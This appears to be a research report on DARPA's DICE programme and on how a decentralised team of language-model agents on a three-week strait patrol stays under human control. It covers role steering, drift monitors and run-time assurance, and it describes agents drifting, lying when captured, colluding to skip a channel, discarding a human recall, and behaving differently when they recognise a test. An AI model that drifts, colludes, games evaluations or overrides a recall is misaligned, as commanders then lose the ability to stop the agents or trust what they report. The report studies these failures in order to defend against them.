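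This is very fast progress, but it doesn't mean that an agent will soon be able to keep watch alone for three weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a 27-hour task may keep an agent busy for only a few hours. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task. Keeping watch is mostly a long series of small problems, each well within a current model's ability. The agent in the strait must still be working on the task it was given when it reaches the last of these problems, and the horizon doesn't measure whether it will be.

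A 50% success rate is also far too low for this mission. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many additional, very short tasks. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99%. This is only a rough illustration, since failures cluster.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift AI time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, suggesting that doublings are not equally hard.

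Agents do worse at real work than on METR's tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours. They did best at monitoring training runs, at 79%, which is perhaps the task closest to keeping watch. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons, meaning the length of task that agents can complete at a given success rate. He calculates that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's method are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work. Part of the gap is expected because METR's tasks are self-contained and real work is messier.

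There is less evidence on very long runs, and it is older. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. Even the best models failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery date. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a larger memory alone may not prevent them. Today's models are much stronger, but none of these tests included an opponent trying to make the agents fail.

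### Four safeguards

Engineers can act on what an agent reads, the model itself, the signs of drift, or the machine the agent controls. Only developers with access to a model's internal workings can use all four. Many of the strongest models are closed, so a team built on three models may well include agents that the engineers cannot steer through the model's internal workings.

| Safeguard | Does it need the model's internals? | How it can make an agent too rigid |
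|---|---|---|
| Managing memory and context | No | It may delete the clue the agent needed |
| Steering activations | Yes | The agent may ignore anything outside its role |
| Monitoring for drift | Only for some signals | It may flag a good new idea as drift |
| Run-time assurance | No | A cautious backup takes over too often |

**Managing memory and context.** Software outside the agent keeps the orders and limits in a file the agent can't edit, and includes them in the model's input at every step. It stores each observation with its source and time, and marks which entries are guesses. When the record gets too long, the software summarises old entries but leaves the orders unchanged. Every few hundred steps, it can restart the agent with only the orders and the checked observations. A restart removes bad habits the agent has picked up from its own record, but not false entries that passed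 the checks. The agent also loses anything it learned that wasn't stored, such as which trawler captain always ignores radio calls.

DARPA sketches a way to keep an agent in its role by steering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

1. Engineers ask the model the same questions with and without an assigned role, such as "observer", and record the activations.
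2. They subtract one set from the other. The difference, *v*, is the role vector, a direction inside the model that corresponds to the role.
3. While the agent works, software shifts each activation *h* towards the role: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

The weight *α* sets the balance between obedience and adaptability. The agent can still drift if *α* is too low, but if it is too high, an aircraft steered towards "observer" may keep filming a sinking boat instead of calling for help. The evidence so far is limited because, as DARPA acknowledges in its briefing, existing methods assume single requests rather than long tasks that need continuous control. For closed models, the call for proposals suggests influencing the agent through its memory and context instead, or designing rewards and penalties that make good behaviour its best option.

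**Monitoring for drift.** A monitor compares an agent's behavior with its role and raises an alarm when the gap grows too large. It can use the agent's actions and messages, or check how closely the agent's activations match the role vector, but only the first method works for closed models. It can also read the agent's written reasoning, although according to the briefing, that reasoning may misrepresent the real reason for a decision. The monitor has to compare behavior with the original orders, because if it only compares each day with the day before, an agent can drift a long way in small steps without triggering an alarm.

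False alarms are the main difficulty. The 40 agents take about 400,000 steps in total. If the monitor wrongly raises an alarm at one step in 1,000, it will produce 400 false alarms. At a drift rate of one in 10,000 steps, there would be about 40 real cases. Supervisors would face around 20 alarms in each working window, nearly all of them false. The first response should therefore be automatic and simple, such as reloading the orders and pausing the agent's permission to jam. A person needs to look only if the alarm comes back. A stricter monitor catches drift sooner, but it also interrupts more agents that are doing their job in an unusual but acceptable way.

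**Run-time assurance** pairs a complex agent that engineers can't verify with a simple controller that they can verify. The agent steers as long as the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over. Just before that stops being true, a switch hands control to the simple controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

Suppose a boat must never come within 500 metres of another vessel. The two are closing at 20 metres per second, the simple controller needs 30 seconds to turn the boat away, and the switch checks the distance every 5 seconds. The gap could shrink by 700 metres before the boat has turned away, so the switch must be set to act at 1,200 metres. Engineers can check this calculation without knowing anything about the language model that is steering. US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014.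 If a jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system takes over and pulls up. It has saved pilots who had passed out.

Run-time assurance restricts what a drifting agent can do, but it doesn't bring the agent back to its task. A boat can keep a safe distance from every vessel while watching the wrong ones. Run-time assurance works best for limits that simple software can check, such as distance or speed, and it depends on accurate sensor data. Opponents can also exploit it. If a boat always turns away at 1,200 metres, they can push it out of the strait by sailing straight at it.

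The eight planning programs are harder to protect, because no simple manoeuvre makes a bad plan safe. The nearest equivalent is falling back on the last plan a person approved. That plan will be out of date, so the commander should approve one that the team can follow for several days without doing much harm.

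## Keeping the team sound when some agents fail or are captured

Even an agent that never drifts from its task can sink, lose its antenna or fall into the opponent's hands. The other agents then have to share out its work and stop relying on its reports. In theory, the 40 agents in the strait can still agree with each other when up to 13 of them send false messages. But they run on only three models, so a single flaw can affect 14 of them at once. Each agent should therefore check the signature on a human order and, if it is valid, obey the order whatever the other agents have decided.

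### Sharing out work by auction

A team without a central planner can divide its work by auction. In DARPA's example, each agent that receives the mission has three options.

- It can pass the mission on unchanged because it has no relevant skill.
- It can bid for the part it can do and offer the rest to other agents.
- It can offer to do everything that is left, usually after earlier bids have reduced the mission to a job for one agent.

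Bids can carry a cost, such as fuel, and the agents use some form of consensus to choose between them.

Suppose a planning program in the strait receives the order to keep watch. It bids to draw up the patrol schedule and offers the watch duties to other agents. A boat bids for the southern channel and an aircraft for the northern one. If the aircraft crashes on day six, its neighbours auction only the northern channel, and the bidder with the most fuel takes over. The other agents carry on as before. A replacement aircraft could join the team by bidding for any task on offer.

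In *AgentNet*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a small team of language-model agents that works much like this. Each agent forwards a task, splits it or carries it out. The link between two agents strengthens when the work they pass along succeeds.

An auction depends on agents bidding honestly. A compromised boat can win the job of watching the southern channel by offering to do it for almost no fuel, then falsely report for days that the channel is empty. DARPA expects such false commitments, along with failures timed to do the most damage. The team can assign two agents to each important area, preferably running different models, but this leaves fewer agents to watch other areas.

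### How many messages a recovery may take

DARPA also limits how many messages the agents may exchange to recover from a loss. For *n* agents, the limit is proportional to *n*² in the first phase, *n* log *n* in the second and ideally *n* in the third. The constant factor is unspecified; the table sets it to one and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Phase | Agents | Order | Messages per recovery | Per agent | Messages in the whole mission |
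|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | *n*² | 250,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | *n* log *n* | About 61,000 | 12 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | *n* | 100,000 | 1 | 1 million |

With a budget of *n*² messages for *n* agents, every agent can contact every other. With *n* log *n*, messages have to follow tree-like paths, and with *n*, each agent sends about one message. If the first phase's *n*² budget still applied to 100,000 agents, one recovery could take 10 billion messages.

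A bidder asked DARPA why it wanted both fewer and more messages. DARPA answered that the recovery budget measures efficiency, while the mission total measures scale. But in the first two phases, a single recovery that used its full budget would take more messages than the total for the whole mission. In the third phase, ten such recoveries would use up the mission total. The teams that run the tests will have to reconcile the two figures.

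For the 40 agents in the strait, the three budgets are 1,600, about 213 and 40 messages. The smallest suits a jammed radio link but leaves little room for checking, because neighbours that send only one message each can't compare what a suspicious boat has told them.

### Reaching agreement when some agents lie

A crashed aircraft goes silent, but a captured one may report to the northern boats that a vessel is hostile and to the southern boats that the same vessel is harmless. Conflicting reports like these are an example of a Byzantine fault, a failure in which an agent may behave arbitrarily.

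The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants. The commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

Three agents can't meet these conditions if one of them may be lying. Suppose a lead boat sends orders to boats B and C.

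1. The lead boat tells B to leave, but C reports that the lead boat told it to stay.
2. If C is lying, the lead boat is loyal, so B has to leave.
3. If the lead boat is lying, it may really have told C to stay. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it leaves in both.
4. By the same reasoning, C stays.
5. A lying lead boat can therefore make two loyal boats do different things.

In general, *n* agents can tolerate *f* agents that send false messages only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. The 40 agents in the strait can tolerate 13, since 3 × 13 + 1 = 40. If the team loses one aircraft, it can tolerate only 12.

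Splitting the team makes it much weaker. A separated group of ten can tolerate three lying agents, so an opponent can defeat the group by capturing four of its members, even though the whole team could have tolerated three times as many.

The bound also assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that agents know who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. It further assumes that every agent can reach every other directly. Danny Dolev showed in 1982 that without those direct links, any two agents need at least 2*f* + 1 separate routes between them to tolerate *f* liars. For 13 liars that means 27 routes, which is unrealistic in a jammed strait.

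Digital signatures help. If the lead boat signs its orders, B and C can show each other what they received and prove it if the lead boat sent them contradictory orders. C can't forge an order from the lead boat. As long as messages arrive on time, loyal agents can then agree no matter how many other agents lie.

Jamming takes away most of this advantage, because agents can't tell a silent peer from a delayed one. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that the bound of 3*f* + 1 then applies even with signatures. If 13 of the 40 agents may never answer, the team must be able to decide after hearing from 27. But the 13 silent agents may be loyal ones cut off by jamming, and 13 of the 27 may be liars, leaving 14 loyal agents, which is just enough. Planners should therefore use the stricter bound. A captured boat also still holds its key, so it can sign false reports of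 what it has seen.

The team can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if every loyal agent mistakes a decoy for a warship.

### What agreement costs

Agreement also takes many messages. Dolev and Rüdiger Reischuk showed four decades ago that any deterministic method that tolerates *f* liars among *n* agents needs at least on the order of *f*² + *n* messages, a result restated in *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026). Civit and Gilbert (2023) proved in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* that the *f*² part applies to every non-trivial kind of agreement, so designers can't avoid it by settling for a weaker kind.

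For 40 agents and 13 liars, this comes to roughly 200 messages, which is manageable. In DICE's third phase, a collective of 100,000 agents could in principle tolerate 33,333 liars, but *f*², the square of the number of liars, would then be about 1.1 billion. If the team is limited to about 100,000 messages, the same formula allows for roughly 300 liars, ignoring constant factors.

Methods that use random choices can work with fewer messages if designers accept a small chance of failure. Another way to reduce messages is to need less agreement. DARPA asks bidders how their teams would act safely without full consensus. In the strait, the planners have already done part of this by giving each vehicle its own jamming permissions before launch. An agent can use its permissions without a vote, and a captured agent can't gain more by voting. The team can save its messages for decisions where a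 mistake does little harm, such as who watches which channel.

### Language models are poor at agreeing

These bounds describe what a well-designed method can achieve. Language models that simply talk to each other do worse. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran hundreds of simulations in which agents had to settle on one number. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number and could all message each other. Even without liars, groups failed to agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few liars lowered the success rate further. Most failures were time-outs or stalled discussions, and few came from a liar subtly shifting the result.

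A stalled discussion is safer than a wrong decision to jam a radar, but it can leave a channel unwatched for hours. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) confirmed that language-model agents can fail to agree even when few enough of them lie for a classical method to succeed. Adding a classical filter, which limits the influence of extreme values, restored agreement in fully connected groups and improved it in some others. This is a good reason to let ordinary software run the vote and use the models only for the judgements that go into it.

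Filtering also works for answers in words, under favourable conditions. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested teams of four strong agents, two weak agents and one hostile agent. In an earlier method, agents reported their confidence and the others favoured confident answers. The hostile agent claimed complete confidence, and average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 69% to 14% in a fully connected team.

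Lee and colleagues instead had each agent score its neighbours' answers itself, discard up to three that scored lower than its own, and then revise its answer. Accuracy stayed at about 69%. Discarding up to three answers is safe only if the team has enough links that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with four or more neighbours outside that group. Jamming can cut enough links to break this condition, even if no agent is captured.

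These tests also used questions with a right answer that each agent could check for itself. An aircraft in the north can't check whether a boat 50 kilometres to the south is armed. It can only compare reports, which may all come from the same flawed model.

### Why three models are too few

If 40 agents run on three models, one model must run at least 14 of them. A flaw that made every copy of that model fail (a common-mode failure) would therefore exceed the 13 faults the team can tolerate, even if the opponent had captured no agents.

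If a team runs on only three models, adding agents doesn't help it survive a flaw in the most widely used one. That model runs at least a third of the agents, and the team can tolerate faults in slightly less than a third. The same limit applies in the Byzantine generals problem, where three generals can't cope with one traitor. With four models running ten agents each, the team can tolerate a flaw in one model plus three more faulty agents.

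The same arithmetic applies within a separated group. If a group of ten agents uses three models, at least four agents run the same one, so a flaw in that model could cause more than the three faults the group can tolerate. Four models would be enough if no model ran more than three of the ten agents, so planners should also distribute the models across both sides of the strait.

Exceeding the bound removes a guarantee but doesn't make failure certain. Fourteen agents that make the same honest mistake would still lose a simple vote to the other 26. They become much more dangerous when a few captured agents vote with them, since seven more votes would give them a majority.

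Four models aren't necessarily independent either. DARPA's briefing cites the hypothesis that AI models come to represent the world in more similar ways as they improve. DARPA counts this as an advantage, because one method of control might then work on every agent. But one decoy might also fool every agent. Models with similar representations don't necessarily make the same errors, but if two of the four shared a flaw, 20 agents could fail together. Testers should therefore measure how often the four models are wrong about the same vessels.

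Mixing models seems to have a modest effect on a decentralised team's performance. When Yang and colleagues mixed models, accuracy on 100 reasoning questions fell from 86% to 81% in a team of three but rose from 79% to 85% in a team of five. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing test. Decentralised teams did 2 percentage points better than teams built only on the strong model, while centrally coordinated ones did 12.6 points worse.

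The greater burden of adding a fourth model falls on people. The officer who answers for the team must already understand three models whose outputs indicate confidence in different ways. A fourth would need its own trials and add to the officer's training. If the officer ends up only half understanding the four models, they may be a worse safeguard than if they had learned three well.

For the strait, a fourth model is probably worth adding for agents that identify targets, because a shared identification error could lead to jamming that nobody can stop for hours. The model has to be good, since a weak one would only add faults. If the officer can't learn it in time, it would be better to keep three models and let the team decide fewer things by vote.

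### Are decentralised teams more resilient?

DICE is based on the hypothesis that peer-to-peer coordination and control of each agent can produce large, adaptable teams that stay reliably resilient. The evidence so far supports parts of this hypothesis.

DARPA cites AgentNet among its supporting evidence. Teams of three agents matched or beat four other multi-agent systems in eight of nine comparisons, which covered mathematics, reasoning and the use of software tools. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentNet answered 86% of the reasoning questions correctly, against 53% for MetaGPT, which gives agents fixed roles in a set workflow. But another system, GPTSwarm, also reached 86%. Yang and colleagues describe their design as fault-tolerant, but they didn't report a test in which agents failed or lied. Their results show that a small team can work well without a central planner, but not whether it would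 survive an attack.

Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, with nine models and equal computing budgets. They used each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | Nobody, and software joins their answers at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% |
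| Decentralised | All agents with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A central planner with all agents, and some agents with each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | A central planner with each agent | 4.4 | 46.3% |

Central coordination limited errors best because the planner checked each agent's work before using it. The independent teams did worst because nobody checked the agents' work. Agents in decentralised teams do check each other, but a decentralised team that loses its links starts to resemble an independent one, so jamming may spread errors as well as delay messages.

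By a simpler measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, a much smaller difference than the figure of 17.2 suggests. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams.

The kind of task mattered more than how the team was organised. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent and decentralised teams 75% better. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In the strait, it therefore makes sense to divide the watch by area and have the same agent approach, identify and report a given vessel.

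The comparison is weak evidence about contested environments because the teams had at most nine agents, nobody jammed their messages, and the planner never failed or was captured. Centralised teams look good when their planner survives, but DICE's main argument is about what happens when it doesn't. In a decentralised team, a compromised agent at first misleads only its neighbours. But those neighbours pass on what they accept, so a false report can still spread unless agents record where each claim came from.

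Large groups of agents can also go wrong without an opponent. In its 2026 call for proposals, DARPA cites Moltbook, a website where AI agents post to each other, as an example of a collective that became less orderly and less useful without being attacked. This is weak evidence about military teams, since agents on a public website have different owners and no common mission, but it suggests that agents won't cooperate usefully just because they can talk to each other.

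Agents may cooperate in ways that defeat the mission's purpose. Two aircraft in the strait could learn that they both save fuel if neither bids for the most distant channel. Each would be following its own rules, but the channel would go unwatched. DARPA wants its testers to build scenarios that provoke such collusion.

DICE may not finish its central comparison between decentralised and centrally orchestrated teams. The two will compete only in the first phase, which focuses mainly on benign conditions. The second phase focuses on attacks, with a robustness evaluation due around May 2028, but decentralised teams will then compete only against each other. The results should show which decentralised team resists compromise best, but not whether a well-protected central planner would have done better.

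### A human order is not one vote among forty

All these methods help agents agree with each other, but a commander needs them to obey orders. DARPA expects teams to replan when the mission changes, but its auction example doesn't specify what happens if a later order contradicts what the agents have already agreed.

A filter against false answers could easily block a genuine order. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores incoming answers with its own model and discards the worst. Suppose the officer recalls the team because of a ceasefire while the agents are following a suspicious boat. An agent that doesn't know about the ceasefire would treat "abandon the watch" as a bad answer from an unreliable neighbour, so the team could discard the order even if no agent were compromised.

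A better arrangement would follow Lamport and colleagues' original problem, in which the lieutenants exchange messages only to make sure that they are all obeying the same order. They don't vote on whether the commander is right. In the strait, each agent should check the signature on an order itself and obey at once, without waiting for the others. The team can use its auctions to decide how to carry out the order, including which boat leaves first.

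If agents receive orders in different sequences, they follow the one with the highest number. If two officers issue different orders with the same number, agents follow the more restrictive one.

Agents should not be able to outvote a recall, even though they may know something the officer doesn't, for example that the route home is mined. They should be free to choose another route and to report the problem. Letting them overrule the officer would end human control of the team, which is worse than ending a mission by mistake.

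A stolen key is more dangerous when agents obey orders without a vote, because 40 sceptical agents might notice an odd order. The protection has to come from the "never" class and from the separate keys for recalls and renewals.

### When the messenger loses its reputation

DARPA wants teams to keep a shared record of each agent's reputation and isolate those that behave badly. The team would respond the same way whether an agent had broken down, drifted or been captured. This defence is simple, but an agent that obeys a human order before the others have received it can look as if it is behaving badly too, because it leaves its post, refuses new tasks and contradicts its neighbours.

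AgentNet's rule for updating links, which its designers intended for efficiency, shows how quickly this could matter. After each task, the weight *w* of the link between two agents becomes

*w*′ = *αw* + (1 − *α*)*S*

where *S* measures how well the task went and *α* sets how much the past counts. The team removes links whose weight falls below a threshold. Suppose *α* is 0.9, the link starts at 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a boat obeys a recall and refuses every new task, *S* is 0 each time, and the weight falls to 0.48 after seven refusals. The others then cut the link, and if that boat was the only one in contact with headquarters, they lose the recall order too.

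An opponent could deliberately cause the same result by having captured agents accuse the boat that usually relays messages from headquarters. To prevent this, the team should isolate an agent only when its accusers outnumber the liars the team can tolerate, so that at least one accuser is honest. That means 14 accusers in the full team, or four in a group of ten. The accusers should also include agents running on at least two different models, because agents that share a flaw may all wrongly accuse an agent that doesn't have it.

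An agent's reputation should affect how much weight its reports and bids receive, but its neighbours should accept any validly signed human order it relays, because it can't forge the signature. They should also keep passing orders to an agent they have isolated, since it may be sound and would otherwise miss a recall order. A captured agent could exploit this by flooding its neighbours with fake orders, so they should limit how many unverified messages they will check from any one agent.

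When the team isolates an agent, the next report to the supervisors should include the isolation, the names of the accusing agents, and their evidence. Only a person should be able to restore an isolated agent's permission to jam, since captured agents could otherwise vouch for one another.

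## Testing the team and judging the case for its safety

Nobody can run enough missions in the strait to show by trials alone that the team is safe. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 missions without a failure, which would take 17 years if 21-day missions ran one after another. The commander therefore needs an argument that combines trials with other kinds of evidence. The most important parts of that argument should rely on simple locks, because engineers can check a lock far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

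### A safety case for the strait

Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also lists the doubts that could overturn it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

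A safety case covers only "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so it doesn't automatically carry over to other uses. For example, a case for this strait would not cover a busier one.

For the example mission, the top claim is that the team uses no lethal force without a named officer's approval. It rests on four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
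|---|---|---|
| Each weapon has a lock that opens only for a valid signature | A proof of the lock's program, and tests of the hardware | Someone who captures a boat might bypass the lock |
| Only the named officer or the named backup can sign | Checks on who holds the keys | Someone may have copied a key |
| An approval works only for one target and a short time | Trials with expired approvals and swapped targets | The agents may mistake another vessel for the target |
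| The agents have no other way to use lethal force | A list of everything each vehicle can do | A boat could ram a dinghy |

If all four claims are true, the top claim follows. The claim about the target is the weakest. The lock can check the signature, the time and the boat's position, but not whether the vessel ahead is the one the officer approved. If an agent mistakes a trawler for an approved minelayer, it will present a valid approval and the lock will open. Planners can reduce this risk by limiting each approval to a small area and a few minutes, and by requiring agents running on two different models to match the vessel to the officer's picture. Trials must then measure how often the agents still misidentify the vessel.

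A team could also satisfy the top claim while jamming a radar that guides a ferry, or while the officer approves every request without reading it. A complete safety case needs separate top claims about jamming, recall and the officer's decisions.

Safety cases work best for machines whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Developers often have to judge the model by comparing it with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. A commander might argue that the team is no more likely than a crewed patrol to fire without authority, but there may be no good figure for how often crewed patrols do so. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration, because models are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft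 or nuclear plants. A safety case is easier to make for the locks in the strait, because they are ordinary hardware and software.

### What DICE will test

DICE's tests could become a major source of public evidence about teams like this one. A separate test team builds the simulation and supplies the agents, and the competing research teams add their methods of coordination and control. In month 8, notionally September 2027, DARPA plans to compare the decentralised teams with a centrally orchestrated one. The test team may keep improving this baseline until the evaluation, so the decentralised teams should not be competing against an outdated system. From month 13, the decentralised teams will compete against each other. The test team will withhold the scenarios for the last contest, in month 35, so the competitors can't tune their methods to them.

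DARPA's simulation includes no physical vehicles, and DARPA expects an evaluation in it to take hours or days. The tests will therefore reveal little about how supervisors cope with a three-week watch.

The test team instructs some agents to act as if they had failed, been compromised or gone rogue. In the first phase, the decentralised teams must cope with ordinary failures in 20% of their agents. In the second, 20% may lie or collude. In the third, the share of failed or compromised agents rises to 33%, close to the theoretical limit on the share of lying agents a team can tolerate.

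When testers tell some agents to act as if they were compromised, they know exactly which agents are lying, can place them anywhere and can repeat the run. They learn how a team copes once an opponent controls some of its agents, whatever method the opponent used, but not how easily an opponent could gain that control. An agent told to play a traitor may also be less convincing than a real one, because it overacts or because its safety training holds it back. An opponent who captures a boat could let it behave normally for two weeks and then change a single report. Testers can therefore use these runs to rule out a team that isn't ready, but a team that passes may still fail against a real opponent.

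None of DARPA's published metrics measures a person's ability to redirect or stop the team of agents. A score for mission success could reward ignoring a recall, because a team that obeys one on day nine completes less of its mission. The test team may close this gap, since it can still extend the metrics. DARPA also expects to release the test platform publicly, so outsiders could add a recall test.

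Outsiders may not see the most relevant results. Under a DARPA guide (2026), test results are controlled information if they come from applying the programme's techniques to defence-relevant platforms or datasets. DARPA also expects competitors that use closed models to rely heavily on older versions, so a buyer who installs newer versions can't assume the results still hold.

### How many missions are enough?

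Suppose each mission has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* missions all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time.

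| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure | Time if run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | Under 2 years |
| 1% | About 300 | 17 years |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 172 years |

Ten missions without a failure would take seven months and still could not rule out a failure rate of 25%. To rule out a rate of 1%, the testers need about 300 missions without a failure, or about 470 if one fails. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high if the team can use lethal force without approval.

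Ten teams working in parallel could finish 300 missions in under two years, but they would need 400 agents. AI models also improve so fast that the navy would probably want to replace its models before the trials ended.

### What simulation, short trials and proofs can add

A simulator can run thousands of missions quickly, but a perfect record bounds only the failure rate in that simulator. The bound applies to the strait only if the simulator reproduces the causes of real failures as often as they occur there. If nobody has modelled how salt on a lens blurs the outline of a boat, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Testers should therefore check whether the simulator correctly predicts the results of the few trials they can run at sea.

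If the risk is the same every day, shorter trials don't reduce the total testing time. Ruling out a 1% failure rate per mission would still take about 6,300 one-day trials, or 17 years. Testers can save time only by concentrating on dangerous moments. For example, the team can expect about ten false alarms per mission, so 3,000 staged false alarms would represent 300 missions. Staging 30 a day would take 100 days.

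This shortcut assumes that the team can break the rule only during an alarm, and that agents behave the same on day 20 as on day one. Testers can check the second assumption by starting some trials with agents whose memories come from a three-week simulation.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including the ones an opponent would choose. Engineers can prove that the lock's program never releases a weapon without a valid signature. The proof assumes that they have stated the rule correctly, that the hardware runs the program as written, and that nobody has stolen the key. It can't show that the agents identified the right boat or that the officer decided wisely.

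The statistics also hold only if real missions resemble the trials, but an opponent chooses conditions instead of sampling them at random. Suppose the agents confuse two vessels only in a combination of light and traffic that arises by chance in one mission in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that none of 300 trials would include it.

Reviewers should therefore also give a skilled opposing team full access to the design and have it search for failures. If the team finds none in six months, that suggests a similar opponent would need longer to find one, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. DICE's contests between teams may provide some evidence of this kind if each side can adapt to the other.

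### When agents recognise a test

Trials can also mislead if the agents behave differently when they recognise a test. DARPA's briefing lists gaming of evaluations among the threats from advanced AI. *EvalDetectBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how well models detect tests, describes how a model that detects one may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

 

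Most of the evidence in developers' safety cases comes from such evaluations (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026), so either error could undermine the whole argument.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. How much this changes what models do is less clear. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which reasoning about being in a test could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between settings. Reviewers need evidence about both whether a model recognises tests and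 whether it acts differently when it does.

Testers can look for signs in a model's writing that it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which tested attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

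The agents would probably recognise a coarse simulation of the strait. Testers can make this harder by replaying sensor data from real patrols, and they can compare the agents' behaviour in simulation with their behaviour at sea. They should also consider the opposite mistake, in which an agent on a real mission thinks it is in an exercise and treats a real ferry as part of it. The lock avoids both problems because it applies the same check in a test and on a mission.

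### Testing control itself

Since DICE's published metrics leave out human control, a reviewer should ask for separate tests of it.

| Test | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Issue a recall at a moment the opposing team chooses | Hours until the last agent stops |
| Agents reached | Split the team, and have some agents refuse to pass the recall on | Share of agents that have obeyed after 6, 24 and 72 hours |
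| Change of orders | Announce a ceasefire halfway through | Share of agents that drop the old task |
| Limits after a split | Cut the team into groups that can't communicate | Total uses of the jammer, which must not exceed 8 |
| Decisions after silence | Give officers reports and requests for which the testers know the right answer | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals |

Some organisations already measure the time to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system that tracks the company's research workloads, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works over the company's own infrastructure, so the figure isn't a realistic target for the strait. OpenAI also designed it so that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. The nearest equivalent in the strait is the permission to jam, which lapses if nobody renews it.

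Testers should separate delays caused by the link from delays caused by the agents. If contact windows fail at random, one recall in four will have no working window within 24 hours, however obedient the agents are. More relay aircraft might fix that, but better software can't. If a boat carries on for ten hours after a working window, the agents or their software caused the delay.

Tests of the officers should match the mission's timing. An officer might receive a report after three simulated days of silence and have 20 minutes to handle its requests. The same officer should later judge similar cases with full information and no deadline, so testers can see how many errors come from the silence and the rush.

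The 3/*n* bound applies to people too. If an officer correctly refuses 30 bad requests in a row, the officer's rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 10%. At that rate, a mission with ten false alarms would lead to an attack on about one harmless boat. The officer would have approved every attack, so the top claim would still be true.

### When to approve a mission and when to end it

Someone who doesn't report to the commander should decide whether the safety case is good enough. An official weapon review can't replace this check, because it may not cover the jamming or the planning programs. Reasonable conditions for approval are:

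- Every doubt in the safety case has an answer, or a named person has accepted the remaining risk in writing.
- The opposing team has found no way around the locks that engineers haven't fixed and retested.
- The team has passed the control tests with the same models, software and officers that will take part in the mission.
- The reviewers set the pass marks before they saw the results.

The commander should also decide before launch what would end the mission early. By day 15, people who have invested two weeks in a mission will find reasons to continue. In the strait, supervisors should recall the team if any of the following happens:

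- An agent uses lethal force without approval, or a lock fails.
- The number of times the team has jammed doesn't match its record of permissions.
- More than 13 agents are missing, isolated or under suspicion, which exceeds the number of faults the team can tolerate.
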